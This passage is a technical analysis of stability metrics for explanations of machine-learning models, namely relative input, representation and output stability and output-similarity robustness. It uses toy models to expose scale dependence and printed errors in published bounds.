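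Sources disagree even about which scores are good. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues treat lower as better and mark a log score of −0.78, for Integrated Gradients on German Credit, as the best in its column. The OpenXAI leaderboard describes values closer to zero as better, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. By that rule, the plain gradient's −0.01 would be the best score. DIDSR's code returns 0 when no altered image keeps its label, so an explanation it never tested would get a perfect score on the leaderboard's scale.

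Another way to compare methods with different scales is to rescale the attributions before applying a measure. *Helper Functions*, part of a guide to evaluating explanations from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), lists min–max scaling as a widely used option, which maps the values onto a fixed interval. If the interval is 0 to 1, the smallest attribution becomes zero, so elementwise RIS divides by zero in every explanation.

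### An adaptation to uncertainty attributions

In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) apply RIS to explanations of a model's uncertainty. They run a network many times on the same input, randomly switching off some of its units or weights each time. The variance of the predictions measures the uncertainty. They also explain each run with an ordinary attribution method. A feature's uncertainty attribution is the variance of its attributions across the runs.

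Schiller and colleagues replace the equal-label condition with a tolerance on predicted variance, because an unchanged label is a poor indicator of uncertainty and two variances are almost never exactly equal. They generate 50 perturbed inputs and keep those whose predicted variance differs from the original's by less than 0.05. The inputs compared therefore have similar values of the quantity being explained, which the equal-label condition does not ensure for ordinary attributions.

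The tolerance has units, however, so its strictness depends on the task. One of Schiller and colleagues' tasks is classifying MNIST digits, where the predictions are probabilities, whose variance cannot exceed 0.25. With a tolerance of 0.05, an input with no uncertainty counts as similar to one whose predicted probability has a standard deviation of 0.22 between runs. They report that the variance on MNIST was low, so the condition probably excluded few inputs.

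Schiller and colleagues' other task is predicting the quality of wines from 11 measurements. SHAP got the best RIS, 4.5 and 4.9 for the two ways of switching off parts of the network, compared with 24 to 46 for the gradient-based methods and layer-wise relevance propagation. Yet when they reran SHAP on the same input with different random seeds, the feature rankings were almost unrelated, with average rank correlations of 0.005 and 0.014. They conclude that RIS fails to detect the limitations of random sampling.

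A likely reason is that SHAP spread the uncertainty almost evenly across the features. The entropy of its attributions averaged 2.378 and 2.375, close to the maximum of 2.398 for 11 features. When all attributions are nearly equal, none is close to zero, and small random differences can scramble the ranking without causing large percent changes. This cannot be the whole explanation, because LIME's attributions were almost as even and its average RIS was the worst, at 510 and 173.

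On MNIST, nearly every method scored 0.000. Schiller and colleagues suggest that the measure may be insensitive when there are many features, or that the explanations really were that stable. The scores could also result from dividing by pixel values to calculate the percent change in the input. Most pixels in these images are black, and if the network received them as zero or close to it, slight noise would make that change enormous and push every score towards zero.

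The averages are unreliable in any case. The standard deviation of the scores across inputs was about 9 times their mean on the wine data and 22 times on MNIST. With 500 inputs and no negative scores, this ratio cannot exceed about 22.4, and it reaches that value only if one input accounts for the whole total. The MNIST averages therefore mostly reflect one input per method. Schiller and colleagues also found that a few extreme outliers produced the high averages on the wine data, and they consider the mean an inappropriate summary of RIS.

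## Relative representation stability

Relative input stability (RIS) uses only the predicted label from the model, so it cannot show whether an explanation changed because the model's computation changed. Relative representation stability (RRS) instead divides the change in the explanation by the change in the model's hidden activations. The idea of comparing an explanation with something inside the model predates the relative measures and comes from a type of network that produces its own explanations.

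### Self-explaining networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, designed networks whose output, in the simplest case, is

f(x) = θ₁(x)·h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)·hₖ(x).

The concept encoder h turns the input into a small number of concepts, such as types of pen stroke in a handwritten digit. The function θ gives each concept a coefficient, which may depend on the input. The concepts and their coefficients are the explanation. Since the network uses the coefficients to make its prediction, an abrupt change in them is a change in the model itself, not an error from a separate explanation method.

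If θ could vary freely, the network would be no easier to interpret than any other. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore require θ to be "locally difference bounded" by h. For every input x₀ there must be a radius δ > 0 and a number L such that

‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L·‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ for all x within δ of x₀.

This is the local Lipschitz condition with distance measured between concepts instead of inputs. The network is supposed to be roughly linear in its concepts, not its pixels, so changes in its coefficients should be compared with changes in the concepts. Two neighbouring inputs with identical concepts must have identical coefficients, but if their concepts differ a lot, their coefficients may too, even when the pixels are almost the same.

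The condition is hard to enforce directly, so they add a penalty during training,

‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖,

where J(x) is the matrix of the concepts' derivatives with respect to the input. By the product rule, this equals the length of h₁∇θ₁ + … + hₖ∇θₖ, so it is zero if the coefficients are constant. It is only a proxy for the condition, because changes in different coefficients can cancel in the sum.

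The penalty and the condition can also differ in the other direction. We can write the ripple model, f(x1, x2) = x1 + sin(100·x2)/100, as a self-explaining network whose concepts are the raw features and whose coefficients are 1 and sin(100·x2)/(100·x2). The coefficients are (1, 0) at both (1, 0.2π) and (1, 0.21π), but the gradient changes from (1, 1) to (1, −1). The penalty is 1 at both points, so training would discourage the ripple even though the coefficients hardly show it.

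On MNIST digits, the penalty reduced test accuracy only slightly, from 99.11% without it to 98.7% at the strongest setting. On two tabular datasets, there was a trade-off between stability and accuracy, but the penalty often improved accuracy as well.

### An uneven comparison

To measure stability, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched near each input for the largest value of

‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖.

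"Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks" replaces h(x) with x for LIME, SHAP and the other methods, which gives the ordinary local Lipschitz estimate. It reports that the self-explaining networks were consistently and substantially more stable than every other method.

For COMPAS and the UCI tabular datasets, the concepts were the raw features, so all methods had the same denominator. The comparison is uneven wherever the concepts are learnt, as in the networks listed for MNIST and CIFAR-10. If the learnt concepts move ten times as far as the input, a network whose coefficients change as much as another method's attributions gets a tenth of that method's score. The scale of the concepts is also arbitrary. Multiplying every concept by 10 and dividing every coefficient by 10 leaves all predictions unchanged but makes the score 100 times smaller.

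The search was also uneven, but in the opposite direction. It could follow gradients to find the worst perturbation for the paper's own self-explaining networks, but used the limited Bayesian optimisation described earlier for the other methods. The stronger gradient search tends to make these networks look less stable by comparison.

*CoxSE* (2024), which applies self-explaining networks to survival analysis, avoids the problem by dividing by the change in the raw input for every method. It also measures the angle between explanations instead of the distance, because the scale of the output has no meaning in the models it uses. Two of its self-explaining models were still more stable than SHAP applied to a conventional network, although a linear model was the most stable. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) keeps the change in concepts as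 the denominator. Its printed formula has f, the network's output, in the numerator, although the text describes the stability of the coefficients.

A more serious weakness of dividing by the change in concepts is that the condition limits how fast the coefficients change relative to the concepts, but not how fast the concepts change relative to the input. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) exploited this in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*. They trained a self-explaining network with 12 concepts on MNIST and searched for small changes to an image that kept the label but altered the concepts. An altered 9 still looked like a 9, and the network still classified it as one, but its concepts were close to those of a 2.

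The coefficients generally stayed the same during this attack. The numerator of the stability ratio was therefore small while the denominator was large, so an explanation that had changed drastically would get an excellent score.

Zheng and colleagues also attacked PrototypeDL, a network whose concepts are the input's distances to 15 learnt prototypes. Its coefficients are constant, so it scores 0 for every input. Yet for one image of a 2, the attack changed the closest prototype from a 2 (distance 0.23) to a 0 (distance 0.94). Zheng and colleagues suggest separately limiting how fast the concepts may change with the input.

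### The definition of RRS

RRS applies the same idea to ordinary networks and to any explanation method. Let z(x) be the list of activations in a chosen hidden layer. Agarwal and colleagues define

RRS(x) = max ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ₚ / max(‖(z(x) − z(x′)) / z(x)‖ₚ, ε_min).

Relative representation stability (RRS) differs from RIS only in its denominator, which is the relative change in the model's hidden activations rather than in the input. If a 1% change in the input changes the hidden activations by 30% and the explanation by 60%, the ratio is 60 under RIS and 2 under RRS.

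The rationale is that a model may use "different logic paths", for example by activating different neurons, to reach the same label for two inputs. The circles example from the first section illustrates this. If the path changes, the activations should change too, and the larger denominator then offsets the change in the explanation. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a model's hidden activations are related to its reasoning. But the formula also requires the percent change in the activations to measure how much the reasoning changed.

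*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) addresses the same problem differently, by comparing explanations only between inputs that the model identifies as similar, so it doesn't need to divide by a change in the model. Agarwal and colleagues mention additional checks that the model behaves normally on the perturbed inputs, but the only conditions they state are a limit on the distance and an unchanged label.

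RRS requires access to the model's internals, even when the explanation method does not. It also requires choosing a layer, which the definition does not specify.

### The choice of layer

In the 2022 experiments, the neural networks had one hidden layer of 100 units, and Agarwal and colleagues used that layer's values before the ReLU as the representation. For logistic regression, they used the output of the linear layer before the softmax, the function that converts logits to probabilities.

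The toy models show how much the ratio depends on this choice. Written as a network, the kink model has two hidden units, x and x − 1 before the ReLU. The ripple model's hidden units are x1 and 100·x2 before the sine, and x1 and sin(100·x2) after it. The table uses the same moves as before, and the explanation is always the exact gradient. Each entry is the ratio for one pair of inputs, not the maximum over a neighbourhood.

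| Model and layer | Elementwise | Normwise |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, before squaring | 1 | 1 |
| Quadratic, after squaring | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ripple, before the sine | 40 | 28 |
| Ripple, after the sine | 2 / floor | 1.4 / floor |
| Kink, before the ReLU | 0.67 | 471 |
| Kink, after the ReLU | 0 | 554 |

For the ripple model, x2 and 100·x2 both change by 5%. Before the sine, the elementwise ratio is therefore 40, the same as under RIS. After the sine, each hidden unit has the same value at both points, because sin(20π) and sin(21π) are both zero. If the software counts 0/0 as no change, the denominator falls to the floor. With a floor of 0.000001, the score is 2 million.

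The second attribution changes sign because the sine is rising at one point and falling at the other. The gradient depends on the slope of the sine, but an activation taken after the sine gives only its height. In a network with one hidden layer, the values before the activation function completely determine the slopes, so the gradient of the logit can change only if these values do. This is a good reason to measure the layer before its activation function.

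For the kink model, the hidden values before the ReLU go from (0.999, −0.001) to (1.002, 0.002). The first changes by 0.3% and the second by 300%, so the vector of elementwise percent changes has a length of 3. The gradient changes by 200%, so the ratio of gradient change to activation change is 2/3. Normwise, the activations move only about 0.0042 from a vector of length 0.999, so the ratio is 471.

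In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the gradient of the logit changes only if at least one unit changes sign. A unit that changes sign contributes more than 1 to the elementwise denominator, because its change is larger in magnitude than its original value. So whenever the gradient changes, the denominator is above 1, and the elementwise RRS of the exact gradient is lower than the percent change in the gradient.

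This fits the rationale, since the change in which neurons are active offsets the change in the gradient. But it offsets errors just as much. If a faulty method reported that the kink model's slope went from 1 to 10 instead of from 1 to 3, its RRS for this pair would be 3, while its RIS would be about 3,000. That RRS is far better than the 40 that the ripple model's exact gradient gets before the sine.

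After the ReLU, the second unit of the kink model goes from exactly 0 to 0.002, so its percent change is infinite and the elementwise score is 0. Units are often exactly 0 after a ReLU, so elementwise division there would often produce infinite or undefined values. Using the layer before the ReLU largely avoids this, which may be another reason Agarwal and colleagues chose it.

### An affine layer carries little information about routes

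With normwise division, the layer before the ReLU has a different drawback. Its values are Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of biases, so they are an affine function of the input. When the input moves, they move by W(x′ − x), whether or not any unit switches on or off. If W stretches every movement by a factor between s and S, the normwise RRS ratio for a pair of inputs lies between

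‖z(x)‖ / (S·‖x‖) and ‖z(x)‖ / (s·‖x‖)

times the RIS ratio. In the kink model, W stretches every movement by √2, and ‖z(x)‖ is almost equal to ‖x‖, so the score of 471 is the RIS of 666 divided by √2. Normwise RRS at this layer is RIS in different coordinates, and the "logic paths" play no part in it.

In a deeper network, the first layer's output may also not reflect a switch in a later layer, whichever division rule we use. Suppose we add a layer before the kink model, and this layer passes x on unchanged. The function is the same for positive x, but the first layer now has one unit equal to x, and RRS at that layer is 666. In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal and colleagues compute RRS from the first layer's output, although the networks have two hidden layers.

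RRS also depends on details of the network that do not affect its output. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's function unchanged. Doing this to the second unit of the kink model reduces its normwise RRS from 471 to 6.7, because the unit that switches now accounts for more of the representation vector's length. The elementwise score stays at 0.67.

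Elementwise division has a similar problem with units that don't affect the output. Suppose we add a hidden unit equal to x − 0.9991 with an outgoing weight of zero. Every prediction and gradient stays the same, but the new unit changes by 3,000% during the move, which lowers the elementwise score from 0.67 to 0.066.

The elementwise score also depends on the number of units. If every unit changes by 1%, the Euclidean length of the vector of relative changes is 0.1 for 100 units but 10 for a million. Replacing each unit with four identical copies and dividing their outgoing weights by four would halve the score. With normwise division, the score would stay the same.

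### Layers in real networks

The Quantus tutorial applies RRS to Integrated Gradients explanations of a large image classifier. The developers expected the score to be sensitive to the choice of layer, so they tried three layer choices on the same eight photographs, with five perturbations of each photograph.

| Layers | Mean RRS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 30 | 84 |
| Layers 3 to 5 | 1,682 | 1,191 |
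| Last convolutional layer | 77,205 | 44,761 |

For most of the photographs, the difference is even larger than the difference between the means. None of the eight all-layer scores is negative, and their standard deviation is 2.8 times their mean, which is possible only if one photograph contributes more than 99% of the total. The other seven must average less than 0.3. Switching from all layers to the last convolutional layer therefore raises the score for most of the photographs by a factor of more than 100,000 on average.

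The number of activations may explain part of this. The Quantus documentation describes elementwise division for RIS, and if RRS works the same way, using all layers makes the denominator much longer. Because the perturbations were random, chance may also explain some of the variation between the three runs, but not a difference this large. The tutorial says the original authors did not specify a layer, but the appendix to their paper specifies one.

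*From Movements to Metrics* (2024), which evaluates explanations of a model that recognises human activities from skeleton movements, computes RRS using the logits as the internal representation. This makes RRS similar to relative output stability (ROS), which divides by the absolute change in the logits. It also defeats the purpose of looking inside the model, because RRS can no longer detect differences in internal computation that leave the logits unchanged.

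Logistic regression has no other layer to choose, so *OpenXAI* leaves RRS out for these models on the grounds that it is equivalent to ROS. With a single logit and no floor, the original definitions make RRS equal to ROS times the absolute value of the logit at x. So the two measures rank explanation methods identically on any one input, but their averages over many inputs can rank them differently because RRS gives more weight to inputs with large logits.

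### The bound on RIS

Agarwal and colleagues also prove two inequalities that connect the relative measures. The first limits RIS in terms of RRS. Let N be the percent change in the explanation between x and x′, and suppose that the first layer is Lipschitz with constant L₁:

‖z(x) − z(x′)‖ ≤ L₁·‖x − x′‖.

Taking reciprocals reverses the inequality, and multiplying by L₁·N gives

N / ‖x − x′‖ ≤ L₁·N / ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖.

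With normwise percent changes, the left side is the RIS ratio divided by ‖x‖. On the right, the fraction is the RRS ratio divided by ‖z(x)‖. Multiplying both sides by ‖x‖ gives

RIS(x) ≤ L₁ · (‖x‖ / ‖z(x)‖) · RRS(x).

This holds for each neighbour x′, and the factor in front of RRS is the same for all of them, so it also holds for the maxima.

The paper inverts the factor. Its appendix correctly has RRS/‖z(x)‖ on one side and RIS/(L₁·‖x‖) on the other, but the next line, which solves for RIS, has ‖z(x)‖/‖x‖ instead of ‖x‖/‖z(x)‖. The correction and the counterexamples that follow are not in the paper.

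A version of the quadratic model shows that the printed bound can fail. Let the hidden unit be z = x/2 and the output 2c·z², which equals c·x²/2 as before. RIS and RRS are both 1 for a very small neighbourhood, L₁ is 1/2, and ‖z(x)‖/‖x‖ is also 1/2. The printed bound states that RIS is below 1/4. The corrected factor is 1/2 times 2, so the bound is 1, which RIS exactly attains. (The paper's strict inequality should also allow equality.)

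The printed bound equals the correct one multiplied by (‖z(x)‖/‖x‖)². If the activation vector has a larger norm than the input, the printed bound is true but looser than necessary. This may often be the case in a layer of 100 units, so the error could easily go unnoticed.

### Elementwise division breaks the first bound

As noted in the previous section, the proof is valid only for normwise division. Under elementwise division, a layer that only rotates the input can break the bound. Suppose the rotation takes x = (1, 1) to about (1.414, 0.025). Rotation preserves lengths, so L₁ is 1 and ‖x‖ equals ‖z(x)‖. Both the printed and the corrected bounds then imply that RIS cannot exceed RRS.

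Now let the second activation increase by a small amount t while the first stays the same. The input moves a distance t, and because both of its features equal 1, its elementwise percent change also has length t. The second activation's percent change is t/0.025, or 40t. RIS and RRS have the same numerator, the explanation's percent change, so RIS is 40 times RRS for this move.

The failure extends beyond a single pair. If the output is z₁ + z₂²/2, the gradient changes only when z₂ does, and any change in z₁ adds to both denominators. The worst neighbours therefore lie along the second rotated axis. For a very small neighbourhood, the exact gradient has an RIS of about 1.41 and an RRS of about 0.035.

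The kink model breaks the bound by a wider margin. L₁ is √2 and the two lengths are almost equal, so an elementwise RRS of 0.67 would limit RIS to about 0.94, but RIS is 666. With normwise division, RRS is 471, and √2 times 471 is 666, so the bound holds with equality.

An elementwise version of the bound does exist. An elementwise percent change of the input is at least ‖x − x′‖ divided by the largest feature, and that of the activations is at most ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖ divided by the smallest activation. Therefore

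RIS(x) ≤ L₁ · (max |xᵢ| / min |zⱼ(x)|) · RRS(x).

In the rotation example, the factor is 1/0.025 = 40, so this version cannot be improved in general. But it is of little use for a real network, because the smallest activation among 100 hidden units is usually close to zero.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated the first bound for all seven methods in their experiments, one of which assigns attributions at random. They report no violations and call the bound tight because it was on average 233% higher than the measured RIS. They plot logarithms and don't say whether this percentage refers to the logarithms or to the scores themselves.

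Finding no violations on three datasets doesn't show that the printed formula is correct, since a bound that is false in general can still hold on them. The paper also doesn't state which factor or division rule the calculation used. With normwise division and the correct factor, a violation is impossible if both measures use the same neighbours and the floors have no effect, so finding none would only confirm that the code works.

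### The bound on RRS

The second inequality limits RRS in terms of ROS. Suppose that the part of the network from the hidden layer to the logits is Lipschitz with constant L₂. The logits then change by at most L₂·‖z(x) − z(x′)‖, and the same steps give

RRS(x) ≤ L₂ · ‖z(x)‖ · ROS(x).

ROS uses the absolute change in the logits, so it does not divide by their length, and the input's length does not appear. The paper prints this factor correctly.

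For the kink model, L₂ is √5, since the outgoing weights are 1 and 2. The output rises by 0.007, so the ROS ratio is 2/0.007, or about 286. The bound is about 638, and the normwise RRS is 471.

Unlike the first inequality, this one still holds under elementwise division of the activations. The elementwise percent change of a vector is never smaller than its normwise percent change, because no entry's absolute value exceeds the vector's norm. If the numerator stays the same, switching to elementwise division therefore cannot raise RRS, and it does not affect ROS, which has no percent change in its denominator. The proofs ignore the floors, however, and either inequality can fail when the factor is below 1 and both denominators have fallen to the floor.

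Combining the two normwise bounds removes the hidden layer:

RIS(x) ≤ L₁ · L₂ · ‖x‖ · ROS(x).

The product L₁·L₂ is an upper limit on the steepness of the whole model. If the model is not steep, an explanation with a low ROS must also have a low RIS. With the printed factor, the activations would not cancel, so the bound would depend on the units of a layer that no longer appears in it.

### Steep layers

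The first layer can magnify a percent change in the input by a factor of at most L₁·‖x‖/‖z(x)‖. If this factor is 50, a 1% change in the input can change the activations by up to 50%. An explanation that changes by 100% could then have an RIS of 100 and an RRS of 2. A layer that is steep relative to the size of its activations therefore allows a high RIS with a low RRS. Multiplying all the layer's weights and biases by 1,000 doesn't change the factor, because L₁ and ‖z(x)‖ increase in the same proportion.

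RIS gives no upper bound on RRS, because a layer can respond very weakly, or not at all, to some changes in its input. RRS then rises towards its maximum of N divided by the floor. For example, the ripple model after the sine has an elementwise RIS of 40 and an RRS of 2 million.

RIS and RRS have the same numerator, the percent change in the explanation. For any one neighbour, dividing RIS by RRS cancels that numerator and leaves the percent change in the activations divided by the percent change in the input. This ratio is the same for an exact gradient as for attributions drawn at random, so a high RIS with a low RRS is not evidence that the explanation changed for a good reason.

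## Relative output stability and comparison at equal outputs

Relative representation stability (RRS) needs access to a hidden layer, which the owner of a model may not give. Agarwal and colleagues therefore define a third measure, relative output stability (ROS), for black-box models, which users can query but not look inside. It keeps the percent change in the explanation as its numerator and divides by the change in the logits:

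ROS(x) = max ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ₚ / max(‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ₚ, ε_min).

Here h(x) is the model's logit, or the list of its logits if it has several, and the outer maximum again runs over neighbours with the same predicted label.

The denominators of RIS and RRS are percent changes, but the denominator of relative output stability (ROS) is an absolute difference. If the explanation changes by 20%, the ratio is 2 whether the logit rises from 4 to 4.1 or from 400 to 400.1. The ratio also depends on the number of classes. If a classifier has 1,000 classes and every logit shifts by 0.1, the Euclidean norm of the change is about 3.2, so the ratio is about 32 times lower than it would be for the predicted class's logit alone.

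### The scale of the logits

The quadratic model f(x) = c·x²/2 shows the effect of dividing by the absolute difference in outputs. When x goes from 1 to 1.01, the gradient changes by 1% for any c, and the output rises by 0.01005·c. ROS is therefore 0.995 for c = 1 and 0.00995 for c = 100. Multiplying all logits by 100 improves the score by a factor of 100 without changing any predicted label. ROS thus reintroduces the dependence on scale that RIS removed, but in the opposite direction from the local Lipschitz estimate, which was 100 times worse for c = 100.

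For a model with one feature and a very small neighbourhood, the ROS of the exact gradient is

|f″(x)| / f′(x)²,

which is the normalised curvature divided by the steepness. If two models have the same normalised curvature, the explanation of the steeper one gets the better score.

A steep model improves the scores of wrong explanations as much as those of correct ones. Suppose a method correctly gives the slope of f(x) = x at one input but overstates it by 50% at a second input 0.01 away. The explanation changes by 50% and the output by 0.01, so the ratio is 50. If the method makes the same relative mistake on f(x) = 1000x, the output changes by 10 and the ratio falls to 0.05.

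Real networks also differ in the scale of their logits. *BUMP* (2026) compares two networks trained to classify small photographs and finds that each logit of one is roughly a constant multiple of the corresponding logit of the other. The training loss can also have a large effect on the scale. In *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), the logit vectors of networks trained with cross-entropy had an average length of 11.52, compared with 0.78 for networks trained with squared error. The networks' confidence separated correct from incorrect answers about equally well (0.842 and 0.836 on a scale where 1 is perfect). If the changes in the logits differed by a similar factor, explanations of the first group would look about 15 times more stable under ROS only because their logits are larger.

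One possible correction is to divide the change in the logits by the model's median gap between its two highest logits, which would make the factor c cancel in the quadratic model. *Caliber* (2026) divides by this median for a different problem, adding noise to the scores that a model returns, so that the same amount of noise means the same thing for different models. It notes that the gap may be ten times larger in a big image classifier than in a small one.

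The scale of the logits matters less when researchers compare explanation methods on a single model. Every method then has the same denominators, so multiplying the logits by 100 divides all the scores by 100 and does not change the ranking, unless some denominators are at their minimum allowed value.

### Logits or probabilities

Quantus also describes the denominator as a change in the logits, but the OpenXAI leaderboard describes it as a change in the predicted probabilities. Using probabilities reverses the effect of scale. Suppose the quadratic model's output is the logit of a two-class model, so the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−f)). For c = 1, the probability rises by about 0.0024 during the move, and the ratio is about 4.2. For c = 100, the probability is so close to 1 that it hardly changes, and the denominator falls to its floor. With a floor of 0.000001, the ratio is 10,000. Multiplying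 the logits by 100 therefore makes the score more than 2,000 times worse.

Logits can also change when the probabilities do not. If a model's two logits go from (5, 3) to (7, 5), they move by a Euclidean distance of 2.8, but both probabilities stay the same. If the explanation changes a lot, ROS computed from logits would then be much lower than ROS computed from probabilities. Which is right depends on whether the explanation is of the logit or the probability.

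Not every black-box model provides its logits. Some interfaces return only a label, which rules out ROS, and others return the log-probabilities of the few most likely classes. Each log-probability is a logit minus a number that depends on the input and is the same for all classes. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open language models can explain closed ones, notes that a few log-probabilities are not enough to recover this number. Subtracting one log-probability from another cancels it, so a user could measure how much the difference between two classes' logits changes, but not how much each logit changes.

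### Neighbours with the same output

ROS has a more serious problem when the output changes little or not at all. The kink model's ratio is about 286 because its gradient triples while its output rises by only 0.007. In the ripple model, f(x1, x2) = x1 + sin(100·x2)/100, the gradient's second entry changes by 200%, but the output is 1 at both points. The ratio is then 2 divided by the floor, a constant used only to prevent division by zero, so it is 2,000 with a floor of 0.001 and 2 million with a floor of 0.000001. These ratios are large even though the gradients are exact in both models.

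If a continuous model has one logit and at least two features, almost every input has neighbours with exactly the same output. The exceptions are inputs at a peak or a trough. The true maximum is therefore at least the percent change in the explanation at a neighbour with the same output, divided by the floor. This maximum depends on the floor unless the explanation stays constant wherever the output does.

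Relative output stability (ROS) can be large even for a linear model with a correct explanation. Suppose f = x1 + x2 and the explanation is gradient times input, which gives each feature's exact contribution. The contributions then equal the inputs. Moving from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9) correctly changes the explanation, but the output stays at 2. The explanation's relative change has length 0.141, so with a floor of 0.001 in the denominator, ROS is 141. RIS is exactly 1 because the input has the same relative change as the explanation.

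In practice, researchers try a limited number of random neighbours and rarely find one with exactly the same output, but the more they try, the closer they get to an equal output. For this linear model, with equal Gaussian noise in both features and a floor of 0.000001, the median score is about 32 with the 50 neighbours that Agarwal and colleagues used. With 200, the Quantus default for RIS, it is about 130. The score grows roughly in proportion to the number of neighbours until it reaches the limit set by the floor. It therefore means little on its own, but it can still be used to compare methods tested on the same neighbours.

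An adversary can find these neighbours deliberately, as Dombrowski and colleagues did when they gave a picture of a dog the explanation for a cat. Such attacks produce a high ROS because they greatly change the explanation but hardly change the output. If the output changed by 0.001, as was typical in their tests, and the explanation changed by 100%, the ratio would be 1,000.

ROS gives good scores to explanations of steep models, even when the explanations are bad. It gives very bad scores to faithful explanations of curved models whose output stays level. Dividing by the change in output is a sensible way to allow for changes in the model only if an explanation should change in proportion to the output, and a gradient need not.

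### Choosing inputs with similar outputs

A measure can limit the change in the output instead of dividing by it, as Kiourti, Singh and colleagues do in *Rethinking Robustness*. They object that the usual tests choose inputs that look similar to people or are numerically close, but that the model may not treat as similar. The result then depends partly on how well the model withstands small perturbations, so a weakness of the model can be mistaken for a weakness of the explanation method.

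They call x̃ similar to x if two conditions hold:

|F(x) − F(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x̃‖ ≤ ρ.

F is the logit of the class predicted for x, δ is a tolerance on the output, and ρ limits the distance between the inputs. Output similarity-based robustness (OSR) is the average of ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖ over the similar inputs, so lower is better. It has no denominator and doesn't rescale the attributions.

Random noise is a poor source of such inputs because it often changes the classification. In an example from Kiourti and colleagues, uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel changed the classification of about half of the images, and noise of up to 0.06 changed it for about 85%. They therefore generate the inputs with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator network turns random numbers into images and a discriminator network learns to tell these from real ones. A GAN is normally trained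 on a large dataset of real images and learns to produce new examples of the same kind. Kiourti and colleagues instead train it on about 1,500 copies of the one image they want to test, so the generator learns to produce images that resemble it.

The method adds two terms to the generator's loss. One favors images that keep the predicted class, and the other depends on the distance between the logits. Without the second term, reproducing the original image would minimize the loss. Each image needs its own GAN, which takes about 46 seconds to train for a CIFAR10 photograph and three minutes for a 224 by 224 pixel chest X-ray. The method sets no explicit value of ρ and relies on the copies to keep the generated images close to the original.

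The logit term in the paper does not match the definition. Let D be the original image's logit minus the generated image's logit. The printed penalty is δ − D when D is below δ, and zero otherwise. With δ = 5, an image with the same logit as the original gets a penalty of 5, while an image whose logit is 5 or 50 lower gets none. This pushes the logits at least 5 apart, whereas the definition requires them to be at most 5 apart. Kiourti and colleagues report that the generated images stayed within the tolerance and did not cluster at its edge. Either their code differs from the formula or the other terms of the loss kept the images within the tolerance.

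They deliberately set a high tolerance of 5.0 to cover a wide range of similar images. For a two-class model, a drop in the logit from 6 to 1 lowers the probability from 99.8% to 73%, so the model may be much less certain about an input that counts as similar. They also note that a very large tolerance leaves the class as the only effective limit. The condition is then hardly stricter than requiring the same label, and Ju and colleagues argued that matching labels can hide different reasoning.

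The effect of a fixed tolerance also depends on the scale of the logits. For the networks with an average logit length of 0.78, a tolerance of 5.0 would exclude practically nothing. For the quadratic model with c = 100, the same tolerance restricts the neighbourhood of x = 1 to inputs between about 0.949 and 1.049.

### Well and badly trained models

Kiourti and colleagues tested whether their measure depends on the quality of the model. For each of three image datasets, they trained an accurate model and an inaccurate one, stopping the inaccurate model's training after one or two passes through the data.

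| Dataset | Well trained | Badly trained |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.1% | 69.0% |
| CIFAR10 photographs | 83.9% | 56.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 94.5% | 76.5% |

They ranked explanation methods with OSR and two older measures. One is a mean sensitivity, based on the raw distance between an input's explanation and those of nearby training inputs in the same predicted class. The other, Robustness-S_r, is the size of the smallest perturbation, restricted to a chosen set of features, that causes a misclassification. Robustness-S_r took too long to compute for the X-rays, so they used it only on MNIST and CIFAR10. Its definition makes it depend on the model's resistance to attack, and its values differed substantially between the well-trained and badly trained models.

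The older measures ranked the methods differently when the model changed. On MNIST, SmoothGrad ranked second for the well-trained model and first for the badly trained one. On CIFAR10, sensitivity ranked Integrated Gradients last for the well-trained model and fourth for the badly trained one. On the X-rays, guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, fell from third to last. OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both models on every dataset.

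Kiourti and colleagues also computed fidelity, which tests whether attributions predict the effect of removing features. They replaced random groups of features with baseline values and correlated the sum of those features' attributions with the change in the logit. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method under OSR but had the lowest fidelity. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were less robust but had higher fidelity. The researchers ask whether there is a trade-off between robustness and fidelity.

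Part of this pattern may come from the fidelity test. Take f = x1 + 2·x2 at the point (4, 1) and remove one feature at a time. Setting the first feature to zero lowers the output by 4, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 2. Gradient times input gives (4, 2), which has a correlation of 1 with these drops, while the exact gradient, (1, 2), has a correlation of −1. The test therefore favours methods that multiply by the input, which SmoothGrad does not do. The plain gradient doesn't either, but SmoothGrad also scored below it, so smoothing probably reduced fidelity somewhat.

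### Equal logits and different gradients

The ripple model passes the OSR filter at any tolerance, including zero, because its two outputs are equal. Its gradients, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are a distance of 2 apart, and OSR penalizes the explanation for the full distance. The table compares OSR with ROS for the same four pairs as before. The explanation is the exact gradient for every pair, and all the pairs satisfy the tolerance of 5.0.

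| Model and move | Change in output | ROS ratio, floor 0.001 | Distance counted by OSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, c = 1, 1 → 1.01 | 0.01005 | 0.995 | 0.01 |
| Quadratic, c = 100, 1 → 1.01 | 1.005 | 0.00995 | 1 |
| Kink, 0.999 → 1.002 | 0.007 | 286 | 2 |
| Ripple, (1, 0.2π) → (1, 0.21π) | 0 | 2,000 | 2 |

OSR avoids the enormous values of ROS because it doesn't divide by the output. However, multiplying the logits by 100 makes the gradient's OSR score 100 times worse, as long as the same inputs pass the filter.

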